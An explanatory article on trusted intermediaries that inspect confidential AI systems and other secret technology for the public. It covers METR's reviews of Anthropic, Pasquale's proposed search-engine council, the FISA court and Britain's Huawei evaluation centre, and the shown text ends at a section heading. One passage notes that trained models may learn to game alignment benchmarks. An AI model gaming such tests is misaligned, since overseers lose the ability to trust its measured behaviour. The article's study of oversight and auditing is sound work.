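# Trusted intermediaries that inspect confidential AI systems on behalf of the public

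## What a trusted intermediary is and why one is used

In AI governance, a trusted intermediary is an expert body that examines an AI company's confidential systems, keeps the company's secrets, and reports its conclusions for the public's benefit. Such a body is needed because outsiders cannot check a company's claims about the safety of its models without seeing material the company will not publish. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, writing about search engines, used the term "qualified transparency" for the general idea of disclosing information to a qualified monitor instead of to everyone.

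Developers of frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability of their time, publish results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon. Some also issue risk reports, in which they make a case for how dangerous their models are. Outside readers can do little with this material. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why they consider a model safe when it often did well on a dangerous task, and they don't share enough for an outsider to judge how far their tests understate what the models can do.

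Omissions are harder to notice than weak arguments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the risk from its models as very low in its first Risk Report, in February 2026. It later raised that rating to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, because the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Contractors use these platforms to chat with models and grade the answers, and Anthropic had run them without its filters against biological-weapons questions. Someone who had only the February report could not have spotted the omission. An inspector with access to the company's systems might have missed it too, as Anthropic's own staff did, but would have had a chance to find it.

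AI companies could help by publishing more, but that probably wouldn't be enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that companies could and should share more than they do, but that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose that independent auditors verify developers' claims using deep, secure access to non-public information, much as financial auditors do with company accounts.

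### The reasons for secrecy

Writers on AI auditing accepted early on that developers have some good reasons to withhold information. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) cited the need to protect commercial secrets and personal information and to prevent the misuse of AI systems. Another reason is that people who know exactly how a test works can pass it without having the quality it is meant to measure.

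A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic cut it before publication. Anthropic said the cuts removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

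Developers omit other information because they fear it would help attackers. They already withhold details of their threat models (accounts of how someone could do harm with a system) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Brundage and colleagues think developers may come to say less about their safeguards too, since describing a safeguard helps people break it.

When a developer can train a model on a test, the model may learn to game it. Companies report their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, which measure whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds it hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game these benchmarks. One remedy is to keep the test questions private. In this case, unlike the others, the inspector has to keep information from the developer.

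People tell chatbots private things, so a developer cannot fairly publish their conversations. But somebody has to read real conversations to check a developer's claim about, say, how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) gives private user data as its example of information that developers cannot share publicly. Privacy law also limits the inspectors. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that European regulators who handle personal data must keep to what is necessary and proportionate.

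Secrecy about weapons or users' conversations protects third parties, while trade secrecy mainly protects the developer, which is therefore tempted to apply the label too broadly. Unlike an ordinary reader, an inspector who has read the full text can check for this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for the model Claude Opus 4.6 and counted five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found the labels broadly fair, but noted that one of the four intellectual property redactions covered material that was commercially sensitive but not intellectual property, and that the public safety redaction also concerned the company's operational security.

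### Three parties and two duties

A developer gives a trusted intermediary access to its systems and records. The intermediary signs a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids it to reveal specified information, then examines the material and reports its conclusions to the public without most of the evidence behind them. According to Avin and colleagues, an intermediary can vouch for a developer's claim or release the restricted information in anonymised or aggregated form. Either way, the public must trust the intermediary instead of the developer. This benefits the public only if the intermediary knows the field and has less to gain than the developer from a favourable conclusion.

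The inspector owes the developer confidentiality. METR (2026) describes how it protects confidential information using six levels of sensitivity, from public to internally siloed. The levels apply to METR's non-public access to models, its relationships with AI companies, and its funding. The rules mainly guard against leaks in conversation and through computer systems. They also limit who knows what, which reduces the damage a disloyal employee could do.

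The inspector owes the public candour, which can mean giving more than an honest verdict. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but wrote in a personal capacity, argues for what she calls evidence transparency, in which inspectors publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that the inspector is not lying, but they would no longer have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. Cotra adds that published evidence lets outsiders tell competent inspectors from lenient ones, and lets rival companies learn from one another's safety work. She concedes that redactions make full transparency impossible. In one investigation, METR described its methods but withheld the prompts it had used.

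The two duties conflicted in METR's assessment of research at Anthropic. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing their content. Readers therefore learned the main finding, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They also learned METR's uncertain estimate that the use of AI in research caused most of the speed-up, but they did not see most of the evidence for these conclusions.

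Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked for the unredacted text. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December 2026, accepting that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work but calling this a trade-off that the company continues to assess (White, 2026). Byrne (2026) asked again the same day, this time for a copy in confidence by 11 December, arguing that reasons for not publishing material do not justify withholding it from a committee of Parliament. In effect, he was proposing a second confidential reader who could check METR's work.

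An intermediary can also leave out unflattering material before anyone redacts its report. METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its core assessment, and that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Both choices are defensible, and METR stood by its conclusions, but a reader comparing companies would have wanted to know what it left out.

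### Five questions about any inspection

How much the public gets from an inspection depends largely on its terms. Five questions bring these out.

1. Who appoints and pays the inspector? A company that can choose among inspectors may shop for a gentle one, and Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and its auditors. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they evaluate and should not depend on it. Money is not the only tie, however. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of them.

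2. What may the inspector see? The answer can be anything from the product that every customer uses to the company's internal records.

3. What must it keep secret? A contract may protect a short list of items or everything not yet public. Anthropic's right to redact METR's assessment of its research extended to any non-public information.

4. Who has the last word on publication? Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under terms that let Anthropic veto their review outright or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the changes they made after its comments were minor. The reviewers had worked from a single document, Anthropic's internal Risk Report, so they had far less to give away than the METR team that studied the company's research. A veto is still the harsher power, because the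 public may never hear of a review that a company has blocked.

5. What happens after a bad finding? The developer may fix the fault, delay a release or do nothing. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found problems that developers then addressed before release, Brundage and colleagues report. Earlier, Avin and colleagues had made meaningful consequences a condition of the whole scheme: an audit adds to trust only if failing it costs something.

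### Kinds of access

| Kind of access | What the inspector can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs to a model and read its outputs, and nothing more |
| Grey-box | Also read some further values, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words |
| White-box | Examine the model's weights (the numbers that training has set) and its internal computations |
| Documents and interviews | Read internal records and question staff |
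| Employee-like | Use the company's internal tools, documents and staff on roughly the terms its own employees have |

Black-box access is the access any chatbot user has, though an inspector may get it before release. Cen and Alur argued in 2024 that auditors should have at least this much. A model's response to a query is evidence only about that model. The same test works on systems of quite different design, costs relatively little to repeat, and exposes no proprietary code. But queries cannot reveal what the developer intended or whether it followed good practice, so Cen and Alur would add other sources of information for those questions. There is separate evidence on how much access each purpose requires.

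The last two rows of the table move from inspecting the model to inspecting the company. For its review of a pilot risk report by Anthropic, METR (2025) received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In October 2026 Anthropic went further and brought six METR employees into its offices as embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work on a company's premises or inside its systems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools.

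Testing a model shows what it can do and how it behaves under given conditions. Inspecting the company also covers who can use the model, how well the firm guards it against theft, and who decides that it is safe to release. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an evaluator examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole organisation. They argue that risk comes from how software, computing hardware and governance interact, and that a model can do harm even if the developer never releases it. For example, questioning the public version of Claude would not have uncovered the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. METR reached a similar conclusion about its own work and announced in its November 2025 progress report that it would periodically assess each company as an entity instead of focusing on single models (METR, 2025).

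Even with wider access, an inspector may still have to take the company's word, because staff may show only the records they choose. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and judge the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

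### Regulators, consultants and uninvited researchers

A regulator can legally demand documents and punish a company that refuses. A trusted intermediary usually gets access because the developer has agreed, and the developer can change its mind. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The point about authority is hard to dispute, and it applies to any voluntary inspection. Such an inspection can still be useful, since METR was able to tell the public how much of its evidence Anthropic had removed. But publicity is a weaker sanction than a fine, and Brundage and colleagues (2020) argued that private auditing should complement government regulation, not replace it.

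Even a public body may need a company's permission to inspect its AI systems. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that a leading British AI safety institute did not get to test Anthropic's newest model in September 2026 because the company chose not to hand it over.

A hired consultant may see as much as a trusted intermediary and keep the same secrets, but works for the client, who can withhold the findings. Cen and Alur similarly distinguish external auditors, whom the audited organisation hires under a contract that sets the scope, from third-party auditors, whom it does not hire. AI inspectors do not fit neatly into either category, because a developer may invite them in and set their terms while they report to the public. One inspection can also serve two audiences. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report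 to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version.

Researchers who study an AI system without the developer's invitation have no obligations to the developer. They can publish without anyone's permission, which the METR staff who studied Anthropic's research could not do. Much of what the public knew in 2021 about harms from AI came from such researchers, mainly academics and investigative journalists, who according to Avin and colleagues had limited access to the systems and often met with hostility from the companies. But uninvited researchers can test only what a company has put on the market, and Brundage and colleagues expect that developers may keep some of their most dangerous systems for internal use.

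## The origin of the idea in proposals to inspect search engines

Between 2007 and 2010, legal scholars in the United States proposed that experts inspect the secret algorithms that ranked websites, on the public's behalf. Frank Pasquale, then a law professor at Seton Hall University, developed the idea most fully. His *Beyond Innovation and Competition* (2010) discusses internet intermediaries, the firms that stand between users and online content, and focuses on search engines such as Google and internet providers such as Comcast. He uses "intermediary" to mean the company being inspected, not the inspector.

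His clearest example of hidden misconduct was Comcast, then the largest broadband provider in the United States. The company interfered with its customers' file sharing by sending data packets disguised as the customers' own. One annoyed customer spent six weeks working out what was happening. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated only after the customer and several reporters had uncovered the interference. In 2010 an appeals court ruled that the FCC had no authority over how a provider manages its network.

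### Why competition and innovation fell short

Most writers on internet policy relied on the market to prevent such abuse. They expected customers to leave a company that treated them badly, innovators to offer something better, and antitrust law to deal with any monopoly that prevented this.

Pasquale doubted that customers could switch to a competitor. The law professor Tim Wu had told Congress that 94% of Americans had at most two broadband providers to choose from. Others contested the figure, partly because the data that companies gave the FCC were trade secrets. In search, the leading firm's advantage grew with use. If 100 people enter the same query on one day and all choose the third result, the engine can put that result first the next day, so the engine with the most users has the most data for improving its results. Google's terms of service also forbade the automated collection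 of results that a rival might need to catch up.

Pasquale was no more hopeful about innovation. Supporters of network neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favour some content over others, wanted to protect new online services from the providers. Their opponents replied that a strong provider might be the only firm able to challenge Google. Pasquale saw search engines and providers going into business together, although both sides treated them as rivals. Google and Comcast had both invested in the wireless network Clearwire, and in return Google's search engine was to get its own button on the phones.

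Competition could also make matters worse. People notice price and speed at once but rarely notice what a company does with their data, and providers in need of revenue had begun looking for ways to sell what they knew about their users. Antitrust law did not help. When Google moved to buy the advertising firm DoubleClick, privacy advocates objected that the merger would combine Google's records of what people searched for with DoubleClick's records of which sites they visited. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, answered in December 2007 that it could review a merger only for harm to competition. Pasquale thought the problem went beyond the wording of the law, because some users regard tracking as a loss and others as a service that brings them more relevant advertisements, and economists have no agreed way to weigh the loss against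 the benefit.

This last argument is the strongest because it would hold even in a market with many competitors. A dozen search engines could compete fiercely on speed and still all mistreat the same website or collect the same data.

### What users could not detect

Economists use the term "credence good" for something whose quality buyers cannot judge even after consuming it. Pasquale applied the term to search and to internet service. A user who looks for a site she knows and does not find it will notice the failure and may switch to another search engine. But she cannot tell when an engine has moved a site from third place to ninth for a bad reason. If she is content with any of the results near the top, neither she nor the search company has a motive to correct the order. The loss falls on the owner of the demoted site, who has no part in the transaction.

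Pasquale worried most about stealth marketing, in which a company pays for prominence without the audience knowing. In 2002, FTC staff had written to search companies recommending that they clearly separate paid results from unpaid ones. According to a study he cited, five out of six users could not tell the two apart. To find out whether money or a business partnership had raised the ranking of a supposedly unpaid result, FTC staff would have had to understand how the engine chose unpaid results, and they had no systematic way to do so.

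Website owners could not find out why their rankings had changed. Pasquale retold the story of 2bigfeet.com, a seller of large shoes that dropped off Google's first page for searches such as "big shoes" in November 2003, just before the Christmas season. The owner, Neil Moncrief, contacted Google several times and said he never got a response. Google suggested that he might have hired a consultant who broke its rules on influencing rankings, but would not say exactly what the rules were. A lawsuit was unlikely to succeed, because Google had twice defeated suits over its rankings by arguing that they were opinions protected by the First Amendment.

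Google may well have treated Moncrief fairly, but Pasquale complained that no outsider could know. As an outsider himself, he could show that search engines had the means and the motive to manipulate results unnoticed, but not how often they did it. He therefore could not say how much an inspector was likely to find.

### Why publication would invite manipulation

Pasquale accepted the companies' main objection to the obvious remedy, which was to make them publish their ranking formulas. Spammers and fraudsters who knew the formula would use it to push their own sites up the list, just as tax evaders would benefit if the tax authority published everything that triggers an audit. More generally, people who learn how a search engine measures them will change what they do.

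He compared ranking formulas with another kind of trade secret. The energy company Halliburton and others had faced accusations that their methods of extracting fuel could contaminate water. If a government published such a method, it could compensate the company for any lost value. Publishing a ranking formula would cost the search engine money too, but it would also spoil the results for all users, which compensation would not repair.

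Pasquale was not persuaded that search engines' ranking formulas should stay secret from everybody. Search engineers described their work as a science of measuring relevance, but he replied that rankings also reflect values, because they determine which businesses and opinions people encounter. Google's guidelines for website owners suggested instead that ranking is a game anyone may play by the rules. He answered that the rules had too many grey areas, and that a firm's place in searches for its own trademark was too serious a matter to leave to chance. People accept the outcomes of markets and elections, he argued, because they can know the rules. He therefore proposed qualified transparency, in which a body capable of detecting abuse would know the rules of search if the public could not safely know them.

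### The proposed council

Pasquale's proposal built on two earlier ones. In *Federal Search Commission*, Pasquale and Bracha (2007) argued for some regulation of search engines' power to manipulate their results, and said that the First Amendment, properly understood, allows such regulation. In the version published the following year, Bracha and Pasquale (2008) favoured an institution resembling the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that rules on American intelligence agencies' surveillance requests.

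Critics questioned both the problem the paper described and the remedy it proposed. Goldman's main objection, in *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines*, was that the paper concentrated on deliberate, manual changes that suppress a particular website for illegitimate reasons. *Search Neutrality* (2012) assessed the commission alongside other remedies and called the problem of devising a remedy intractable. Goldman's objection matters for inspection because an expert with access to the code can find a special rule against one website fairly easily, but it is much harder to determine whether a formula with hundreds of factors is fair to everyone.

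The second proposal came from Danny Weitzner, an internet policy specialist who later joined the US Commerce Department. In October 2007, during the DoubleClick review, he called for an independent panel of technical, legal and business experts to examine Google's privacy practices continuously. The panel would question Google's engineers at public hearings, borrow staff from regulators, publish the questions and answers as they came, and issue an annual report. Pasquale wanted such a panel to examine rankings and providers' handling of traffic as well. This made secrecy a bigger problem, because a company can publicly describe how it handles personal data without ruining its product, but not how its ranking formula works.

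Pasquale proposed an Internet Intermediary Regulatory Council to assist the FTC and the FCC. It would employ engineers and programmers as well as lawyers. Competitors and members of the public could complain to it, and it could open its own inquiries. It would refer disputes it failed to settle to the FTC for search engines and to the FCC for internet providers. It would also publish reports on suspect practices without revealing the companies' secrets. He suggested that it might eventually add a division for social networks. Academics later sought access to social networks' data by other routes.

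He wanted monitoring to be continuous instead of starting after a dispute arose, because companies might not keep the relevant data and officials usually take too long to understand new technology. A standing body would also save courts from learning the subject afresh in each case. A judge or litigant could put a specific question to the council's experts, who would already know the system and could answer quickly.

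To protect the companies' secrets, the council could either hold their information itself, under rules that kept anyone outside its offices from seeing it, or inspect the information without obtaining it. In the second case, its experts would review the material as a group in "reading rooms", possibly over several days, to decide whether a company might have broken privacy or consumer protection law. Pasquale took the model from courts, which sometimes impose similar restrictions when a lawsuit involves trade secrets.

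Members of the House Judiciary Committee had already read documents under such conditions in 2008, when they could see the terms of a proposed joint venture between Google and Yahoo only at a law firm and could not take notes. John Conyers, the committee's chairman, complained that he and his colleagues had been given easier access to documents about the president's terrorist surveillance program. A reading room protects secrets well, but whether it allows a serious inspection depends on details that Pasquale mostly left open, such as how long readers may stay and what they may write down.

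He also declined to say whether the council should be public or private, since each had advantages and drawbacks. Nor did he settle who would appoint and pay its members, or whether a company could demand cuts to a report before publication. He hinted that the government might secure companies' cooperation through the immunity Congress had given search engines and internet providers from many claims of defamation and copyright infringement. He thought some basic reporting duties were a modest requirement in return for that protection. A company that stood to lose its immunity would have had a much stronger reason to admit inspectors than one that risked only bad publicity.

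### The precedents

Pasquale drew on several existing institutions, which differ more than his use of them suggests. His example of a public body was France's data protection authority, the CNIL, created by a 1978 law. Between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m., its members and accredited officers may enter premises where an organisation processes personal data for professional purposes. Organisations must accept these inspections and answer the authority's requests for information. The CNIL had already used its powers to demand the wireless network data that Google recorded while photographing streets for its maps. French inspectors can therefore act without the invitation that a trusted intermediary usually needs.

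As a private example, Pasquale pointed to the National Advertising Division, which the American advertising industry runs through the Council of Better Business Bureaus to regulate itself. The division's lawyers ask an advertiser for the evidence behind a claim, under procedures that protect trade secrets, and recommend changes if the evidence falls short. More than 95% of advertisers comply. The division can refer the others to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and one referral led to an $83 million judgment against a weight-loss company. Pasquale doubted that the scheme would have any force without the FTC behind it. The high rate of compliance is therefore weak evidence that voluntary inspection would work in a field with no such regulator.

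Courts supplied the closest match to a trusted intermediary. In a lawsuit over trade secrets, a judge may appoint a special master, an impartial expert who hears the secret information and reports conclusions to the court. But the parties to the case know what the dispute is about and can argue that the expert is wrong, while members of the public who read an inspector's report on a search engine have neither advantage.

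Pasquale's fourth precedent, the surveillance court, came from national security. He reasoned that if judges could safely handle intelligence secrets to protect citizens' privacy, a similar body could handle Google's secrets. In *Search, Speech, and Secrecy*, Pasquale (2010) acknowledged that critics called the court a rubber stamp, but replied that it at least made an independent party understand and approve what the agencies were doing. The essay also added a newer model, the Treasury's Office of Financial Research, which was about to start collecting details of financial transactions to spot dangers to the whole financial system.

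Pasquale also discussed a program on which Google had worked with Harvard's Berkman Center. It warned users away from websites carrying viruses and let the owners ask for a review. Within days, thousands of owners had appealed, overwhelming the researchers. Pasquale took the program as a sign that companies might cooperate with outside bodies to give complainants some rough justice. The number of appeals also suggests that a council open to complaints from everyone who disliked their place in Google's results would have needed a very large staff.

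### Levine's objection from voting machines

In his 2007 article *Secrecy and Unaccountability*, David Levine had already questioned whether the public can rely on an appointed examiner. He was writing about voting machine software, which manufacturers protected as a trade secret. One proposed safeguard was escrow, in which the manufacturer deposits its code with a third party who may examine it. Levine called it "dubious" that an entity controlled or designated by the government could adequately protect the public. He argued that if a state agency can in effect nullify a law meant to protect the public, the trust on which escrow depends is gone. He also did not think a private examiner would be clearly better.

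Pasquale quoted this passage in a footnote and conceded that any proposal like his would eventually have to address it, but he did not do so there. He also postponed the choice between a public and a private body, which does not answer Levine's doubt because that doubt applies to both.

The best reply available to Pasquale also came from voting machines. After a congressional election in Florida in 2006, the losing candidate wanted to know why electronic machines had recorded no vote in her race on some 18,000 ballots. The manufacturer invoked trade secrecy and stopped the litigants from examining the machines or their software, and the lawsuit never established the cause. An untrustworthy examiner would have been a poor safeguard, but with no examiner the question went unanswered. Levine's objection is therefore a reason to supervise the examiner, for example by letting a second body check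 its work or by publishing as much of its reasoning as possible, but it does not show that secrecy without an examiner is better.

### What became known of the surveillance court

The surveillance court soon became a test of how well a confidential examiner works without such supervision. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). One of the first was an order from the court requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over daily records of all its customers' calls, showing who had called whom, when, and for how long. The law allowed the government to obtain records relevant to an authorised investigation. The judges, who normally hear only from the government, had secretly accepted that this could cover practically everyone's calls.

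Opinions that the government declassified later that year suggest that the charge of rubber-stamping is too simple. In 2009 Judge Reggie Walton found that the NSA was routinely checking call records against thousands of telephone numbers that did not meet the court's standard of suspicion. In 2011 Judge John Bates ruled part of another program unconstitutional and complained that the government had substantially misrepresented the scope of a major collection program for the third time in under three years. Both judges rebuked the agency once they knew what it was doing, but they had learned of the violations from the government itself, sometimes years late. Walton told the *Washington Post* in August 2013 that the court had to rely on the government for accurate information and could not investigate breaches of its orders on its own.

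This undermines Pasquale's defence of the court. The judges were independent and had approved the surveillance, but they had not always understood it, because they relied on the agencies' descriptions of the programs. The court's secrecy also hid how the judges read the law, which the agencies had less reason to conceal than their methods or targets. Similarly, a company may have good reasons to hide its code, but those reasons rarely justify hiding the standards an inspector applied to it.

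The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required the court to designate at least five outside advocates who could receive classified information, and to appoint one in any case that raised a new or significant question of law, unless it found that inappropriate. The Act also required the government to review the court's significant opinions for release, and it ended the NSA's bulk collection of call records under the disputed law. The advocates supplied some of the missing opposition, but they take part only when the court invites them and do not see most applications. *Searching for Accountability Under FISA* (2021) still called for new norms, including adversarial testing, fresh internal reviews by a "red team" that attacks its own side's case, and robust remedies.

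Pasquale's council would have had an advantage over the court because he wanted it to employ engineers who could examine a system themselves. But he gave nobody the task of arguing against the company inside the reading room. The 2015 reform suggests a way to add such an opponent without publishing anything secret.

### From search rankings to machine learning

The idea soon spread beyond search. In 2014, Pasquale and Danielle Citron, another law professor, wrote *The Scored Society*, an article about the scores that lenders, employers and others use to sort people. They proposed that the FTC's technologists test scoring systems for bias and arbitrariness, with access to the data, the source code and the programmers' notes. People with bad scores would get a meaningful chance to challenge them. For credit scoring, they chose a public regulator as the inspector, which Pasquale had avoided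 doing in 2010. His 2015 book *The Black Box Society* extended qualified transparency to finance. He treated disclosure as a matter of degree that depends on how much a firm reveals, to whom, and how soon.

By then machine learning was changing what an inspector would find. A programmer can explain each part of a conventional ranking formula they wrote. In machine learning, a computer derives the model from examples, and the result may make little sense even to its makers. Jenna Burrell, of the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity in her 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*. Companies and governments keep algorithms secret, most people cannot read code, and machine learning at scale does not match the way humans reason. She thought an independent, trusted auditor could help with deliberate secrecy by examining the code in the public interest while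 keeping it confidential. An auditor who can read code also gets around the second problem, but may still fail to understand a machine learning system even with full access to it.

De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, gave the most systematic argument for confining full transparency to oversight bodies. He began from the opposite position, that everyone should be able to see the data, how the model was built, and how people use it to make decisions. He thought this worked for simple ranking systems, such as websites that average customers' reviews of hotels, because a hotel owner who learns that ratings of cleanliness count will clean the rooms. He was more optimistic about openness here than Pasquale had been about search, because a review score measures what customers want.

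Predictive models rely on indirect signs. A bank's model may use a loan applicant's credit card history to predict whether they will repay, and the applicant can change that history without becoming more reliable. De Laat tested his starting position for such models against four objections.

The first was privacy, because a model's training data may contain sensitive records, and once the public can consult them, somebody will copy them for other uses. He concluded that only oversight bodies should be able to demand whole datasets, while individuals could check their own entries.

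The second was that disclosure has perverse effects. Tax evaders who know the warning signs will avoid them. Designers could use only signs that nobody can fake, or build models that adapt to cheating, but in tests on spam filters the adaptive models had so far done only somewhat better than ordinary ones. Disclosure can also stigmatise people. If the public learns that a model treats race or religion as a sign of risk, the targeted group will feel more harassed and others will trust it less. For both reasons, de Laat would let oversight bodies see the model but keep it from the public. Secrecy is harder to accept as a way to prevent stigma than as a way to prevent cheating, because people whom a model treats unfairly have a strong interest in knowing it. He did accept that individuals should receive an explanation of decisions about themselves.

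The third objection was commercial. De Laat was not convinced that companies need secrecy to compete, and noted that some firms prosper while publishing their software. But most companies insist on secrecy, and he expected change to come only after long political battles. As a compromise, he proposed inspection by boards sworn to secrecy, starting with algorithms that serve public purposes such as tax collection and border control. His case for these boards is partly a concession to the companies' power, and would be weaker if the companies had less of it.

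The last objection was that the models are inherently opaque. A simple decision tree is easy to follow, but more accurate methods combine the votes of hundreds of trees, and neural networks rely on many numerical weights. Limiting the audience to experts does not solve this, because they cannot explain such models either and can do little more than check their accuracy. De Laat therefore wanted developers either to use methods that recover an explanation afterwards or to choose models that people can understand from the start, even if they are somewhat less accurate. He cited a model that predicts strokes using a short list of if-then rules.

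De Laat presented the restriction to oversight bodies as provisional. He thought the public should see the models too if developers came to build ones that people could understand and could not easily cheat. He said much less about the overseers. He mentioned others' suggestions of expert panels, campaigning organisations, or an agency for algorithms modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, but did not choose among them. He shows why the public should not have full access, and infers that an oversight body should. That follows only if the body is competent and honest, which Levine had doubted.

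### Seeing a system and governing it

The media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticized the assumption behind all these proposals. They argued that people too readily assume that whoever can see inside a system will understand it, and that whoever understands it can make it change. Their article *Seeing without Knowing*, which first appeared online in December 2016, lists ten limitations of transparency as a way of holding algorithms to account.

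Some of Ananny and Crawford's ten limitations of transparency apply more to publication than to confidential inspection. Disclosure can harm vulnerable people, and an organisation can hide important information in a mass of material. A skilled inspector is harder to overwhelm with documents than an ordinary reader. Ananny and Crawford also criticised treating total secrecy and total openness as the only choices, and qualified transparency was an attempt to find an option between them.

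Other limitations apply fully to inspectors. A system may be too complex for even its designers to explain, which is Burrell's third kind of opacity. It may also change after the inspection, making an accurate report out of date. Continuous monitoring, which Weitzner and Pasquale had proposed, reduces that problem but costs much more. Professionals also have an interest in guarding their expertise, so outsiders have reason to be wary when a small circle of inspectors says that nobody else could judge the evidence.

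Ananny and Crawford also argued that an algorithm is only one part of a larger system of people, institutions and machines, and recommended examining the whole system as well as the code. For a search engine, that would include the advertisers who pay for prominence, the staff who decide what counts as cheating, and the website owners who adapt to both. Pasquale had wanted the council to look for undisclosed payments and partnerships, which do not appear in a ranking formula. An inspector who saw only the formula could certify it as fair even if a business deal determined the ranking.

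Their objection about power is the hardest to meet. They argued that transparency loses its purpose if nobody can act on what it reveals. Pasquale's council could only report, mediate and refer, whereas a bank examiner has a regulator's authority behind him. If the council had caught a search engine selling places in its unpaid results, the FTC would still have had to decide whether to act. In the Comcast case, the FCC did act on what outsiders had found, but the appeals court ruled that it had no authority to do so.

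## Huawei's source code and the British evaluation centre

In November 2010, the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), a secure building in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where British experts could examine the source code of its network equipment. Source code is the text of a program as programmers write it. The centre inspected telephone and broadband equipment, not AI, and Huawei paid for the work for more than a decade. The centre's supervisory board published a report every year from 2015 to 2021, so outsiders can judge how the arrangement worked.

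### Why the inspectors worked for Huawei

BT signed a contract with Huawei in 2005 as part of a £10 billion upgrade of its network. Officials had known of Huawei's interest since 2003 but did not raise the security risk with ministers until 2006, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). Officials feared that the Chinese state might use weaknesses in the equipment to intercept or disrupt British communications. As other operators bought from Huawei, the government suggested an evaluation centre. Huawei agreed to pay for it and had a commercial reason to, since a good record in Britain could reassure other governments.

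In January 2013 the centre had 22 staff, all British and all on Huawei's payroll. Huawei did not begin to release some of the code they needed until March 2012, and two of the five operators that used its products did not use the centre. The committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies on Parliament's behalf, called the arrangement "self-policing" and recommended that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, employ the staff instead.

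Kim Darroch, then the National Security Adviser, rejected that recommendation in his review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone outside the company. GCHQ had also told the committee that the inspectors, as Huawei employees, could use the company's internal database of defects, which Huawei almost never opened to third parties.

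Darroch tried to protect their independence in other ways. GCHQ would lead the appointment of the centre's senior staff, auditors would check every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering, and an oversight board would supervise the arrangement. The board first met in 2014 under Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015), a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government, Huawei, BT and Vodafone. GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed.

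The board's terms barred members from disclosing confidential information without its owner's consent. Even so, the board said in most of its reports that it had needed no confidential annex and that the published text was its full analysis. Readers saw the reasoning behind the board's conclusion, but not the code or the list of individual flaws.

### What the inspectors did

Every inspector needed the same level of security clearance as British intelligence officers. Recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months. In 2017, three failed the vetting and had to leave.

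Each year the operators, the centre and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agreed which products to examine, starting with those that posed the greatest risk. The NCSC approved the final list. Huawei then had 30 days to deliver source code and 12 weeks to deliver hardware. In a product evaluation, the inspectors examined one piece of equipment by itself, using tools they had developed to scan more code than they could read. In a solution evaluation, they tested equipment as part of an operator's wider network.

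When the centre's staff found a flaw, they assessed its likely impact and reported it to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could withhold the details from Huawei until the British side had dealt with the danger. The board disclosed in its *Annual Report 2020* (2020) that they had done this in 2019. By then the centre had 39 staff, who completed 42 product evaluations that year, up from five in 2014.

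### Matching the inspected code to the running code

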